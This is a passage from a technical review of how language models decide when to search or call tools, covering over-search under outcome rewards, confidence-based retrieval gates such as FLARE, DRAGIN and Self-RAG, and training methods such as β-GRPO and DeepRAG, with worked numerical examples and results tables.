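The effect is probably weaker for web search. A model with only a weather tool may infer that it should discuss only the weather, but a search engine covers almost every subject. Still, most studies of over-search compare a model with a search tool to one without. To separate the effect of searching from the effect of having the tool, they would also need to test the model with the tool present but calls blocked.

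### Do models misjudge what they know?

Zeng and colleagues suggest two reasons for unnecessary tool calls, one of which is that models underestimate their own knowledge. To correct this, they paired attempts at the same problem, one with few or no calls and one with many, and trained the model to prefer the attempt with fewer. Calls fell by 82.8% in ReTool-32B, which had already been trained by reinforcement learning with Python, and its accuracy rose on all three test sets. The same training cut Qwen3-8B's calls by only 22.7%. Qwen's accuracy rose on two test sets but fell from 43.3% to 33.3% on the third, a competition exam with 30 problems.

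This is a useful fix, at least for ReTool-32B, but it's poor evidence for the explanation. Training a model to prefer attempts with fewer tool calls should reduce calls whether the model makes them because it misjudges what it knows, out of habit, or for some other reason.

Cheng and colleagues argue that the main problem comes after the model has recognised whether it needs a tool, when it has to act on that recognition. They trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether it needed a tool. The classifier was right in most cases where the model made the wrong choice. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) similarly concludes that the activations reliably indicate whether a tool is needed, even when the model fails to act on them.

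Cheng and colleagues then made the models follow the classifier on new questions, forcing a search when it predicted one was necessary and blocking searches otherwise. On TruthfulQA, this reduced Qwen3-8B's wrong choices from 30.5% to 19.9% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 28.7% to 15.9%, so the activations do contain information that the models fail to use. But every remaining wrong choice was the classifier's mistake, and never searching would have been wrong on only about 26% of Qwen's questions, so 19.9% is a smaller improvement than the drop from 30.5% suggests. A classifier can also pick up patterns that play no part in the model's decisions, so its success doesn't prove that the model "knew" it needed to search. Models misjudging what they know is probably still part of the explanation for factual questions.

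### Why outcome rewards favour searching

Zeng and colleagues' other explanation is the reward used in training. An outcome reward doesn't depend on whether the model searched. If a model gives Claude Shannon's birth date from memory in two rollouts and looks it up in two others, all four get a reward of 1. Every advantage is then zero, so training on that question doesn't discourage searching.

When the two routes differ in accuracy, the reward favours the more accurate one, however small the difference. Let p be the chance of a correct answer from memory, s the chance with a search, and f the share of rollouts in which the model searches. The expected reward is

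$$R = f s + (1-f)\,p = p + f\,(s-p)$$

Under the definition of necessity given earlier, a search is worthwhile only if s − p is greater than its cost c. An outcome reward effectively sets c to zero, so the model can increase its expected reward by searching more often whenever s is greater than p.

The next table shows what this does under GRPO, assuming a large group in which half the rollouts search. The third column uses a penalty of 0.05.

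| Correct from memory (p) | Correct with search (s) | Is searching worth the cost? | Average advantage of searching rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | No | 0 |
| 90% | 92% | No | +0.03 |
| 30% | 80% | Yes | +0.50 |
| 95% | 90% | No | −0.09 |

An outcome reward discourages searching when it makes answers worse, as in the last row. In the second row, it slightly encourages a search that isn't worthwhile. The first row matters more, because the same weights control the decision to search on every question. Training on questions like those in the third row makes the model more likely to search, and some of that tendency will spread to questions it already knows. On those, searching doesn't lower the reward, so training does nothing to reverse the change. Search greatly improved Search-R1's average accuracy, so that kind of training strongly favours searching overall.

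The argument depends on the model not being able to tell familiar questions from unfamiliar ones perfectly. If it could, it might learn to search on the unfamiliar ones and keep answering the familiar ones from memory, although it would get no extra reward for doing so.

Experiments with factual search fit this account. Tang and colleagues trained an agent with only an outcome reward, and by step 50 it searched in almost every rollout. The share of its searches made after it already had enough evidence rose to about 50%. In Zeng and colleagues' mathematics experiments, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 2.2 to 6.8 tool calls per problem during training. The extra calls weren't necessarily wasteful, because the model may have been learning to solve harder problems with the tool.

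A better test is to change the reward and see whether accuracy falls. Zeng and colleagues continued training with a balanced reward, which subtracted a small amount for each tool call in a correct attempt. Average calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7 (66.7%) in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 2.8 to 1.1 (60.7%) in a 32-billion-parameter one. Average accuracy across the three test sets fell by 1.1 points in the smaller model and rose by 0.6 in the larger. Most of the calls the models had learned to make under the outcome reward therefore barely improved their accuracy, at least in mathematics.

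It is harder to tell how far this explains over-search in commercial models, because their developers rarely publish the rewards they use. GPT-5-mini searched only twice when asked about 200 well-known facts, so a model can finish training without the habit of searching on everything. Its developer may have penalized searches during training, shown it examples of when to answer directly, or done something else.

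## Searching only when confidence is low

Developers can cut unneeded searches without retraining the model. They add a *gate*, software that estimates how confident the model is in its closed-book answer and runs a search only if that confidence is too low. If c(x) is the confidence on question x and τ is the threshold, the rule is

$$\text{search if } c(x) < \tau, \quad \text{otherwise answer closed-book}$$

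In the earlier example, where searching gives the right answer 80% of the time and carries a penalty of 0.05, the ideal τ is 0.75, provided that c(x) is the model's true chance of being right from memory. A deployed system has no reference answers to compute a solve rate from, so gates must estimate that chance in other ways.

### Four confidence signals

The survey *Deep Research* (2025) groups methods for deciding when to search according to whether they use token probabilities, agreement among answers, the model's internal states, or its stated confidence.

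| Signal | Formula | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | exp((1/T) Σ log pᵢ) | One closed-book answer |
| Agreement among samples | matching answers / N | N sampled answers, plus the main one |
| Stated confidence | for example (r − 1)/4, for a rating r from 1 to 5 | One closed-book answer and a few more tokens |
| Probe of internal states | σ(w·h + b) | One pass over the question, plus training the probe |

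In the first row, pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th of the T tokens in its answer, so the formula is an average probability per token. Variants use the entropy, the lowest single probability, or the gap between the two most likely options. These measures require no extra generation, but the developer needs access to the token probabilities. Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, got no usable token probabilities from the services they used for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, so they asked the models to state their confidence instead.

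In the last row, h is a list of the model's internal activations, w and b are numbers learned from labelled questions, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The classifiers that Cheng and colleagues trained to predict whether a model needed a tool work in a similar way. A probe can run before the model writes anything but needs access to the model's internals.

The other three signals need a draft answer, and drafting takes time. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) estimated in *Know Before You Fetch* that Qwen3-8B took 107 milliseconds to draft a closed-book answer to a trivia question, and 132 milliseconds to search Wikipedia and answer from one passage. The gate drafts an answer every time but saves the 132 milliseconds only when it skips the search, so it is faster than always searching only if it skips more than 107/132 = 81% of searches. If each search returns five passages,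 which take longer to read, the threshold drops to 53%.

### FLARE, DRAGIN and Adaptive-RAG

Early gates dealt with long answers, where the model may need a new fact partway through. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced FLARE, which checks one sentence at a time. The model drafts its next sentence without search results. If every token in the draft has a probability of at least θ, the sentence stays. Otherwise, the software searches and the model rewrites it. FLARE never searches when θ = 0 and searches for almost every sentence when θ = 1.

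Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Joe Biden and the threshold θ is 0.4. The model drafts "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania", giving "Pennsylvania" a probability of 0.25 and everything else more than 0.4. Because 0.25 is below θ, FLARE runs a search. Using the whole draft as the query could bring back pages about the wrong university, so FLARE either deletes the doubtful word from the query or has another model write a question to search with, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?" It puts the results in front of the user's request, and the model rewrites the sentence with the right answer, the University of Delaware. FLARE then moves on to the next sentence. If the model had given "Pennsylvania" a probability of 0.6, FLARE would not have searched and the false sentence would have stayed.

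FLARE needs no training, but it assumes that a low probability means missing knowledge. A token can also be improbable because there are many ways to word the sentence. Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, tried to filter out such cases by scoring each token as

$$S(t_i) = H_i \cdot a_{\max}(i) \cdot s_i$$

Here Hᵢ is the entropy at that token, a_max(i) is the most attention that any later token gives it (attention is how a model weighs earlier text), and sᵢ is 0 for common function words and 1 for the rest. DRAGIN searches when a score exceeds its threshold. If sᵢ is 1, a token with an entropy of 2.0 and a maximum attention of 0.1 scores 0.2, while one with an entropy of 1.0 and a maximum attention of 0.6 scores 0.6. DRAGIN is therefore more likely to search for the second, even though the model was less uncertain about it. The query consists of the earlier words to which the doubtful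 token gave the most attention.

Adaptive-RAG, by Jeong and colleagues (2024), uses a separate classifier instead of the model's confidence to decide when to search. The classifier, built on the small language model T5-large, chooses between no search, one search and repeated searches based on the question, so no draft is needed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a trigger that takes even less computation, which is the popularity of the person or thing in the question. Popularity is useful because models learn less about obscure subjects.

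### Simple signals against elaborate pipelines

In *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) compared eight recently published pipelines and 27 standard measures of uncertainty. They used Llama-3.1-8B and 500 questions from each of six test sets. The table averages their results over three sets of single-fact questions and three sets that require several facts. The simple gate uses the highest entropy of any token in the closed-book answer. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer.

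| Method | Correct, single-fact (%) | Correct, several facts (%) | Model calls per question | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 41.9 | 23.7 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always search once | 47.3 | 29.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Simple entropy gate | 48.9 | 29.7 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| FLARE | 44.5 | 29.5 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 47.0 | 33.6 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| DRAGIN | 48.1 | 34.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Rowen | 44.9 | 30.0 | 60.8 | 7.7 |
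| IRCoT | 45.1 | 34.3 | 3.4 | 3.3 |

On single-fact questions, the simple gate did at least as well as any pipeline in the table and used much less compute. Rowen, which compares answers across languages and models, made about 60 model calls per question and did worse than searching once for every question. The simple gate was most useful on TriviaQA, where it got 65.0% right with an average of 0.22 searches per question, compared with 63.6% for never searching and 61.0% for always searching.

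DRAGIN and Adaptive-RAG were clearly better than the simple gate on questions that need several facts, probably because they can search more than once rather than because they judge confidence better. IRCoT, which has no confidence gate and searches after each step of reasoning until it reaches an answer, scored slightly higher than either of them. The simple gate can search only once, and it did so on 95–100% of these questions, so it was almost the same as always searching once.

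A direct test of the signals supports the same conclusion. AUROC is the chance that a signal gives more confidence to a question the model can answer than to one it can't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. DRAGIN's signal scored between 0.46 and 0.58 across the six sets, while the average entropy of the answer's tokens scored between 0.62 and 0.74. SeaKR, which uses the model's internal states, scored 0.78 on TriviaQA but only 0.37 on one of the harder sets, and it made 10 to 15 model calls per question.

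The comparison makes some of the simple methods look more efficient than they are. Several of them compare sampled answers, yet their reported number of model calls is about one plus the number of searches (1.6 calls and 0.58 searches in one case), so the count seems to leave out the samples. The omission doesn't affect the entropy gate, which needs only one draft.

### When a gate is worth having

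A gate can easily beat a policy of always searching if searching often makes answers worse. Dong, Qin and Shah therefore compared gates with policies that ignore confidence but read no more passages on average, such as searching on a random half of the questions. When the limit was an average of half a passage per question, a gate based on token probability beat these policies in all seven of their main tests, by 1.0 to 7.5 percentage points. When the limit was one passage or more, the gate did much better only if searching did a lot of harm.

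The rescue rate is the share of questions the model answers correctly only with search, and the harm rate is the share it answers correctly only without search. A perfect gate keeps every rescue and avoids every harm, so it beats always searching by the harm rate and never searching by the rescue rate. Its gain over the better of the two is therefore the smaller rate. When Qwen3-8B answered TriviaQA questions with five passages from Wikipedia, the rescue rate was 14.7% and the harm rate was 13.2%, so a perfect gate would have gained 13.2 points. The real gate gained 5.1 points with a limit of two passages. When the passages came from a small set that usually contained the answer, the harm rate was only 3.7%, and the gate gained at most 1.1 points.

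With drafting time included, the gate kept its advantage in only three of the seven tests. In each of those three, the searches were of Wikipedia and the gate skipped at least 60% of them.

Using a model's stated confidence to decide when to search gives a less certain gain. Sah and colleagues tested their three commercial models on 3,000 questions and scored each answer by its word overlap with the reference. The average score was 40.1 without search, 46.7 when the models always searched and 48.3 when they searched only at low confidence. This last method retrieved 20.4% fewer passages but used 28.2% more tokens, because asking for a draft and a confidence rating took an extra call.

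The gate's choice of when to search may not explain the extra 1.6 points. On one test set, GPT-5.5's confidence fell below the threshold on every question, so the gate searched every time, as the comparison policy did, but still scored 1.5 points higher. That difference must have another cause, perhaps the extra call or random variation between runs. After correction for multiple tests, the gate was significantly better than always searching in 2 of 18 combinations of model and test set, and significantly worse in one.

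### Confidently wrong answers

Suppose a gate draws five closed-book answers and searches if fewer than four agree, so τ = 0.8. The model outputs "Houston" all five times when asked for the birthplace of the singer behind the perfume Curious. Agreement is 1.0, so the gate returns this wrong answer without searching. When asked for Claude Shannon's birth date, the model outputs the right date four times and gets the year wrong once. Agreement is 0.8, so the gate returns the right date without searching.

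Raising the threshold to 0.9 makes this worse, because the gate now searches for Shannon's birth date, which the model can answer correctly without searching, and still accepts "Houston". If a search would find McComb, Mississippi, 80% of the time, the gain from searching is 0.8, far above the penalty of 0.05. But no threshold up to 1 will trigger that search, because the model's confidence in "Houston" is already 1.

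A gate is therefore limited by how well the model's confidence matches its correctness. A model is *calibrated* if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. It can be miscalibrated in two ways, only one of which is easy to fix.

Confidence that is consistently too high or too low is the easy problem to fix. In the test by Sah and colleagues, GPT-5.5's average stated confidence was 0.85, but only 36% of its answers matched the reference exactly. Exact match rejects some correct answers, so the real gap is smaller. A threshold of 0.75 would be far too low for such a model. Sah and colleagues instead chose each model's threshold using a separate set of questions, which gave 1.0 for GPT-5.5 and Gemini and 0.9 for Claude. Correcting the confidence scores doesn't help further if they stay in the same order. Dong, Qin and Shah tried this in 50 combinations of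 test and signal, and no search decisions changed.

The hard problem is confidence that puts questions in the wrong order. Dong, Qin and Shah express a gate's advantage over random searching as a covariance, which comes to

$$\text{advantage} = f \times (G_{\text{searched}} - G_{\text{all}})$$

where f is the share of questions on which the gate searches, G_searched is the average gain from searching on those questions, and G_all is the average gain over all questions. If a gate searches on half the questions and gains 16 points on those, when searching would gain 10 points on average, it beats random searching by 0.5 × (16 − 10) = 3 points. If low confidence doesn't pick out the questions where search helps more, the advantage is zero, whatever the threshold.

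In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, She, Deng and colleagues (2026) found a case close to zero. They gave Qwen2.5-32B 500 questions from each of three medical test sets and measured the model's confidence as the gap between its two most likely options.

| Test set | Correct from memory | Correct with search | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (licensing exam) | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.781 |
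| MMLU-Pro Medical | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.891 |
| MedXpertQA (specialist) | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.506 |

The model's confidence was informative on questions where search made little difference, but not on those where search helped most. Agreement among five sampled answers did little better in a smaller test on the specialist questions, with an AUROC of 0.522, because the model often repeated the same wrong answer. Five ways of correcting the confidence signal raised its AUROC to 0.507 at best.

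This result is partly unsurprising because the specialist questions have ten options, so guessing gets 10% right, and a model that scores 14.8% is mostly guessing. No signal can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones. If the model's confidence were accurate, it would be low throughout, and a sensible threshold would send every question to search.

The tests of newer models are harder to dismiss. Qwen3.7-Plus answered 57.5% of 200 specialist questions correctly from memory, but the AUROC of its stated confidence was only 0.614, compared with 0.869 on the licensing exam. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 41.0% correctly with an AUROC of 0.408, so it tended to be more confident when it was wrong. Its AUROC on the licensing exam was also low, at 0.542, so its stated confidence may be uninformative at any difficulty. However, it made only eight mistakes on that exam, too few for a reliable estimate.

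She and her colleagues recommend searching every time in a specialist field unless someone has checked the model's confidence on questions from that field. That is sensible for medicine, where a missed fact usually does more harm than an unnecessary search. It also means that a gate's good results on ordinary trivia are no reason to trust it in other fields.

### Confidence in the reward

Training can use confidence too. In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first split each rollout into steps. They define over-search as a search step whose answer the model could have worked out from its own knowledge and the earlier steps, and under-search as a step where the model doesn't search and gets the answer wrong.

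One study measured over-search by stopping the model just before each search and having it answer that step's query from memory. The search counted as unnecessary if a second model judged this answer equivalent to the one the first model gave after searching. On four sets of questions that need several facts, the 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 could have skipped 27.7% of its search steps, and a similar agent called R1-Searcher could have skipped 20.2%. Tang and colleagues reported 82.8% for Search-R1, but their figure is the share of questions on which it searched, among those it could answer from memory.

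The measure of under-search is weaker. Wu, Zhang and colleagues looked at each step where a model didn't search, compared its answer with a reference answer from a stronger model, and counted every mismatch as under-search. By this measure, Search-R1 under-searched on 34.0% of these steps and R1-Searcher on 63%. But some of the mismatches were probably reasoning errors that a search wouldn't have fixed.

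They also found that rollouts with more confident search queries were more often correct. They took the lowest probability of any token in a rollout's queries as its confidence and compared the most and least confident of five rollouts per question. Across 16 combinations of model and test set, the confident group was more accurate in ten and tied in six. They built this into the reward in a method called β-GRPO:

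$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct and every search token has probability above } \beta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A correct closed-book rollout also gets 1. Suppose β is 0.4 and the model tries a question four times. It answers correctly from memory, correctly after a search with a confidence of 0.9, correctly after a search with a confidence of 0.3, and incorrectly. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training discourages the search with a confidence of 0.3 as strongly as the wrong answer. It doesn't discourage the search with a confidence of 0.9, even though the model also answered correctly without searching.

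The rule's main weakness in reducing over-search is that it measures the model's confidence in its query, which can be high even when the model could answer without searching. The results are consistent with this explanation. Wu, Zhang and colleagues continued training a 3-billion-parameter Search-R1 model with either the ordinary outcome reward or β-GRPO.

| | Outcome reward | β-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
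| Exact match, average of seven benchmarks | 30.9% | 34.4% |
| Over-search | 21.1% | 19.9% |
| Under-search | 42.0% | 34.7% |

Accuracy rose by 3.5 points, but most of the improvement was in under-search, and over-search hardly changed. In the paper's example, the model trained with the outcome reward guesses that a football club is probably in Brazil and never settles on an answer. The β-GRPO model searches with the question itself as the query, at a confidence of 0.99, and answers "Brazil". Copying the question is an easy way to get high token probabilities, so the reward may favour plain queries over inventive ones.

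In a later comparison, *MetaRAG* (Qi, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which rewards a model for acting on its own judgement of whether it can answer, reports 35.7% accuracy and 2.15 searches per question for β-GRPO at the same model size, though its figures for the seven benchmarks average 1.95 searches. It lists 33.6% accuracy and 2.45 searches for Search-R1. Based on the 1.95 average, β-GRPO appears to search about a fifth less. However, the Search-R1 figures come from another paper, and differences in training may explain some of the gap.

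Changing the threshold β had little effect on accuracy, which was 34.1% at 0.2, 34.4% at 0.4 and 33.6% at 0.6. The starting point mattered much more, because a model trained with this reward from scratch never learned to search effectively. An untrained model probably writes queries with low confidence, so nearly all its searches would score zero, including those that found the answer.

### Fixed thresholds after further training

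A threshold chosen for one version of a model may not suit a later version. Suppose the model's answers with a confidence of about 0.70 are right 70% of the time, and a gate searches whenever confidence is below τ = 0.75. If further training raises the confidence of those answers to 0.85 without making them more accurate, and τ stays the same, the gate stops searching on those questions. If searching would have given the right answer 80% of the time, accuracy on them falls by 10 points, from 80% to 70%.

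Reinforcement learning could easily cause such a shift, because it makes rewarded answers more probable. Lin and colleagues suspected that it had made their model's sampled answers more consistent, which would raise any signal based on agreement. Training can also weaken the signal. Qi and colleagues tested how well token probabilities separated questions that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could answer from those it couldn't. The average AUROC was already poor before search training, at 0.595, and fell slightly to between 0.575 and 0.589 after three kinds of it.

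The best threshold τ can change even if the model's confidence stays the same. If training improves the model's queries, so that searching gives the right answer 90% of the time instead of 80%, the best τ rises from 0.75 to 0.85. Developers therefore need to choose the threshold again after each round of training, using questions with known answers.

β-GRPO keeps the confidence threshold at 0.4 throughout training. Because the reward makes confident queries more probable, more searches should exceed the threshold as training goes on. Once nearly all of them do, the rule works like an ordinary outcome reward again.

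## Teaching a model to write a retrieve-or-answer token

Developers can also train the model to write a token indicating whether to search or answer, instead of leaving that decision to a gate outside the model. Supervised fine-tuning can teach this once someone has decided where the search tokens belong in the training data.

### Toolformer's filter

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model label its own training text. They prompted GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, to insert possible tool calls into web pages, such as a Wikipedia query or a question for a question-answering system. They then ran each call and kept only those whose results made the next few words easier to predict.

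The filter relies on a loss, which is high when the model predicts the text after position i badly:

$$L_i(z) = -\sum_{j=i}^{n} w_{j-i} \log p(x_j \mid z, x_1, \ldots, x_{j-1})$$

Here x_j is the j-th token of the page and z is any extra text placed in front of it. The weights w add up to 1 and drop to zero after five tokens. For a call c with result r, the filter compares

$$L_i^+ = L_i(c, r), \qquad L_i^- = \min\big(L_i(\text{nothing}),\; L_i(c \text{ without } r)\big)$$

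and keeps the call if

$$L_i^- - L_i^+ \ge \tau_f$$

The second option in the minimum stops a call from getting credit for hints in the wording of its own query.

One page gave the length of the Nile as 6,853 kilometers. GPT-J inserted a question about the river's length, the tool returned "6,853 km", and the call scored 2.08, which means the result made the next few tokens about e^2.08 = 8 times as probable on average. If GPT-J had already given those tokens an average probability of 0.5, the score could have been at most 0.69, and a threshold of 1 would have rejected the call. The label therefore depends on what GPT-J can already predict.

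This is close to the gain from searching defined earlier, since it compares the same model with and without the result. However, it measures how well the model predicts the text of a web page, not whether it answers correctly. A search for "Fast train success", prompted by the words "Catch this fast train to success!", returned an article about a song and still scored 0.92. Schick and colleagues also acknowledge that the filter doesn't account for the computation a call requires.

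In most of its tests, Toolformer let the model start a call whenever the call token was among the ten most likely next tokens. It also tested stricter rules on T-REx, a set of statements each missing a fact, and on WebQuestions.

| A call starts if its token is | T-REx: calls | T-REx: correct | WebQuestions: calls | WebQuestions: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never allowed | 0% | 34.9% | 0% | 18.9% |
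| The most likely | 40.3% | 47.8% | 8.5% | 19.3% |
| In the top three | 82.8% | 52.9% | 99.3% | 26.3% |
| In the top ten | 98.1% | 53.5% | 100% | 26.3% |

With the strictest rule, the model made fairly sensible choices on T-REx. It got 44.3% right on the statements where it made no call, well above its 34.9% on all statements without tools. But on WebQuestions it hardly ever searched, so it missed most of the available improvement. The looser rules fixed that by making it search almost every time. Toolformer's reputation for overusing tools therefore comes more from the choice of rule than from the filter.

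### Self-RAG

In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to write four kinds of "reflection tokens", which indicate whether to search and assess the quality of what the model found and wrote.

| Token | Possible values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Yes, no, continue | Whether to search, or to keep using the last passage |
| IsRel | Relevant, irrelevant | Whether a passage contains useful information |
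| IsSup | Fully, partially or not supported | Whether the passage backs up what the model wrote |
| IsUse | 1 to 5 | How helpful the response seems, whether or not it is true |

Asai and colleagues used GPT-4 to create the labels. For the Retrieve token, they prompted it to judge whether finding documents on the web would help produce a better response. They collected 12,594 of these labels, and between 3,831 and 19,317 for each of the other tokens. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, the critic, to imitate GPT-4 at lower cost. The critic matched 93.8% of GPT-4's Retrieve labels but only 73.5% of its usefulness ratings.

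The critic then annotated about 146,000 existing pairs of prompts and responses. If it judged a search unnecessary, it added only a usefulness rating. Otherwise, software searched for passages using both the prompt and the finished response, and the critic checked whether each sentence of the response needed a source. If one did, the software inserted a relevant passage that supported it, or a random retrieved passage if none did. Because the query included the response, these passages probably matched the answer better than those a model can find from the question alone.

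Finally, Asai and colleagues trained separate Llama-2 models, called generators, to reproduce the annotated responses. They left the inserted passages out of the training loss, as Jin and colleagues later did in Search-R1. A trained generator writes all four kinds of token itself, without the critic.

Developers can adjust how often the generator searches without retraining it. It searches when

$$\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})} > \delta$$

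where the probabilities are those of the two Retrieve tokens. Asai and colleagues usually set δ to 0.2 to encourage searching, so the generator searches unless "no" is at least four times as likely as "yes". For a task that required citations, they set it to 0.

One of their test questions was "Who is the author of The Lie?" Suppose the generator gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and "no" 0.6. The ratio is 0.33, so it searches even though "no" is twice as likely. It then drafts a separate answer from each retrieved passage and scores each draft as

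$$\text{score} = p(\text{draft}) + s_{\text{rel}} + s_{\text{sup}} + 0.5\,s_{\text{use}}$$

where the three s terms come from the probabilities of the other reflection tokens. In the published example, the generator used a passage about *Lying*, an essay by Sam Harris. It marked the passage relevant, named Harris as the author of *The Lie*, marked the answer fully supported and rated it 5. With a draft probability of 0.5 and values of 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0 for the s terms, the score would be 2.7. But *Lying* is a different work, and human reviewers judged both the relevance and the support tokens wrong. The draft's own probability can add at most 1 to the score, while the reflection tokens can add 2.5, so mistakes in these tokens can easily decide which answer wins.

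### What Self-RAG improved

Asai and colleagues compared Self-RAG with a Llama-2 model trained on the same prompts and responses but without passages or reflection tokens. At test time, the Llama-2 model received search results with every question. The last column shows the share of citations that supported the text, measured on a set of questions with long answers.

| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA | PubHealth | ARC-Challenge | Citation precision |
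|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG, 7B | 54.9 | 66.4 | 72.4 | 67.3 | 66.9 |
| Llama-2 with the same data, 7B | 48.7 | 57.3 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 5.0 |
| ChatGPT without search | 29.3 | 74.3 | 70.1 | 75.3 | – |
| ChatGPT with search | 50.8 | 65.7 | 54.7 | 75.3 | 65.1 |

These were strong results for a small model in 2023, especially on citations, but they aren't good evidence that Self-RAG had learned when to search. Raising δ to reduce searching lowered accuracy on both datasets where Asai and colleagues tried it, slightly on PubHealth and more on PopQA. In another test, always using only the top passage caused a large drop on PopQA. This test changed both when the model searched and how it chose among passages, but together the two tests suggest that choosing passages mattered more than deciding when to search. Models trained without the critic's tokens or without retrieved passages also did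 much worse.

Self-RAG also seems to have made little use of its parametric knowledge. On PopQA and TriviaQA, only 2% of its correct answers were missing from the retrieved passages, compared with 15–20% for the other models checked.

### The critic's opinion and the model's own failures

Asai and colleagues gave GPT-4 a prompt with worked examples, one of which was "What is the capital of France?" This example was labeled "yes", with the explanation that the fact is widely known but web documents could still help.

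That label is reasonable if the aim is an answer with a source the reader can check, which was one of Self-RAG's aims. But it doesn't show whether the model being trained knows the answer. GPT-4 never tested that model, so the label is the same whether the model always answers "Paris" or never does. The authors checked 20 of GPT-4's Retrieve labels and agreed with 95%, but they used the same instruction and examples as GPT-4. Their agreement shows that GPT-4 followed the instruction, but not that the searches were necessary.

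Labruna, Campos and Azkune (2024), in *When to Retrieve*, instead based the labels on the model's own answers. Their method, Adapt-LLM, has Llama-2-7B answer each training question once without search. If the answer is right, the training data pair the question with that answer. If it is wrong, the data include two examples, one that pairs the question with a search token and one that pairs the question and a supporting passage with the right answer.

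This put the search token on 87.5% of the questions in SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Labruna and colleagues then tested the trained model on PopQA and compared it with versions trained to always search or never search.

| Adapt-LLM's choice | Share of questions | Correct from memory | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 83.9% | 9.9% | 33.4% |
| Answer directly | 16.1% | 62.9% | 57.7% |

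Adapt-LLM's choices about when to search were good on average. Searching raised accuracy by 23.5 points on the questions where it searched and would have lowered accuracy by 5.2 points on the others. But its overall accuracy was only 38.2%, compared with 36.6% for always searching. Adapt-LLM skipped the search on 16.1% of questions, which accounts for 0.161 × 5.2 = 0.8 points, or about half of the gain. The rest came from questions on which both versions searched, so it probably reflects differences in their fine-tuning.

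When Adapt-LLM searched, two-thirds of its answers were still wrong. On SQuAD questions, it scored 89.4% when given the right passage but 22.5% with the top search result. Its training labels were based on whether the model could answer a question without searching, so they didn't reflect whether a search would help. Self-RAG scored higher on PopQA, but that doesn't show which labels are better, because Asai and colleagues used only questions about rare subjects, gave the model more passages and graded answers less strictly.

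### DeepRAG

Questions that need several facts require more than one decision about whether to search. *DeepRAG* (Guan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has a model split each question into sub-questions and try answering each one both from memory and with a search. Three sub-questions give up to eight paths to a final answer. The algorithm explores the paths with the fewest searches first and stops when one gives the right final answer.

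For the question about the birthplace of the singer behind the perfume Curious, the model might wrongly identify the singer as Beyoncé but be able to give Britney Spears's birthplace correctly.

| Who is the singer? | Where was she born? | Final answer | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Memory | Wrong | 0 |
| Memory | Search | Wrong | 1 |
| Search | Memory | Right | 1 |
| Search | Search | Right | 2 |

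On the best path, the model searches for the singer and recalls the birthplace. A single "search needed" label for the whole question would not show that the model can answer half of it from memory.

Guan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 8,000 such questions to imitate the best paths. They then used the fine-tuned model to search for paths again on 2,000 questions, and trained it to prefer the better choice at each sub-question. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions that need several facts, the resulting Llama-3-8B model answered 48.1% correctly with 1.09 searches per question. The same base model, prompted to reason with search results for every question, answered 35.8% correctly. DeepRAG's search decisions had a balanced accuracy of 74%, compared with 65% for a method that used a trained classifier and 50% for FLARE.

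Imitating the correct path with the fewest searches seems to matter. When Guan and colleagues trained on the correct path with the most searches instead, PopQA accuracy fell from 43.6% to 31.3%. Their evidence for the details of the second stage is weaker. On exact match, using only the best path's choices scores 2.5, 1.0 and 0 points higher on three test sets than using choices from the whole tree. They report gaps of about 6 to 13 points, but their table appears to compare F1 scores for the first method with exact match for the second.

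Lucky guesses can distort DeepRAG's labels too, because a guess that leads to the right final answer beats a reliable path that uses one more search.

### Labels that go out of date

Labels made from the model's own answers reflect what it could recall before training, and training changes that. When Guan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to reason without search, using the same data as for DeepRAG, its closed-book score on PopQA fell from 15.2% to 7.9%. For at least 7% of the questions, labels made beforehand would therefore have marked search as unnecessary even though the model now answered wrongly without it.

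Training can also improve recall. In Lin and colleagues' tests, reinforcement learning without search raised Llama-3.2-3B's average closed-book score from 22.0% to 29.6%. Some of that gain may come from tidier formatting, since answers were scored by exact match. Even so, labels made before training would still mark many questions the model could now answer as needing a search. Lin and colleagues suspect that outdated labels held back a method they compared with AdaSearch, though they didn't measure how many labels had changed.

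The obvious remedy is to make new labels after training. DeepRAG does this once, between its two stages. *Self-Routing RAG* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) does it after fine-tuning, without training the model again. It runs the fine-tuned model on a set of questions, checks whether the model's own knowledge or a Wikipedia passage makes the right answer more probable, and stores the result. For a new question, it finds the 30 stored questions with the most similar internal activations and multiplies the probability of the search token by the share of those 30 that favoured Wikipedia. It searches if the product exceeds a threshold.

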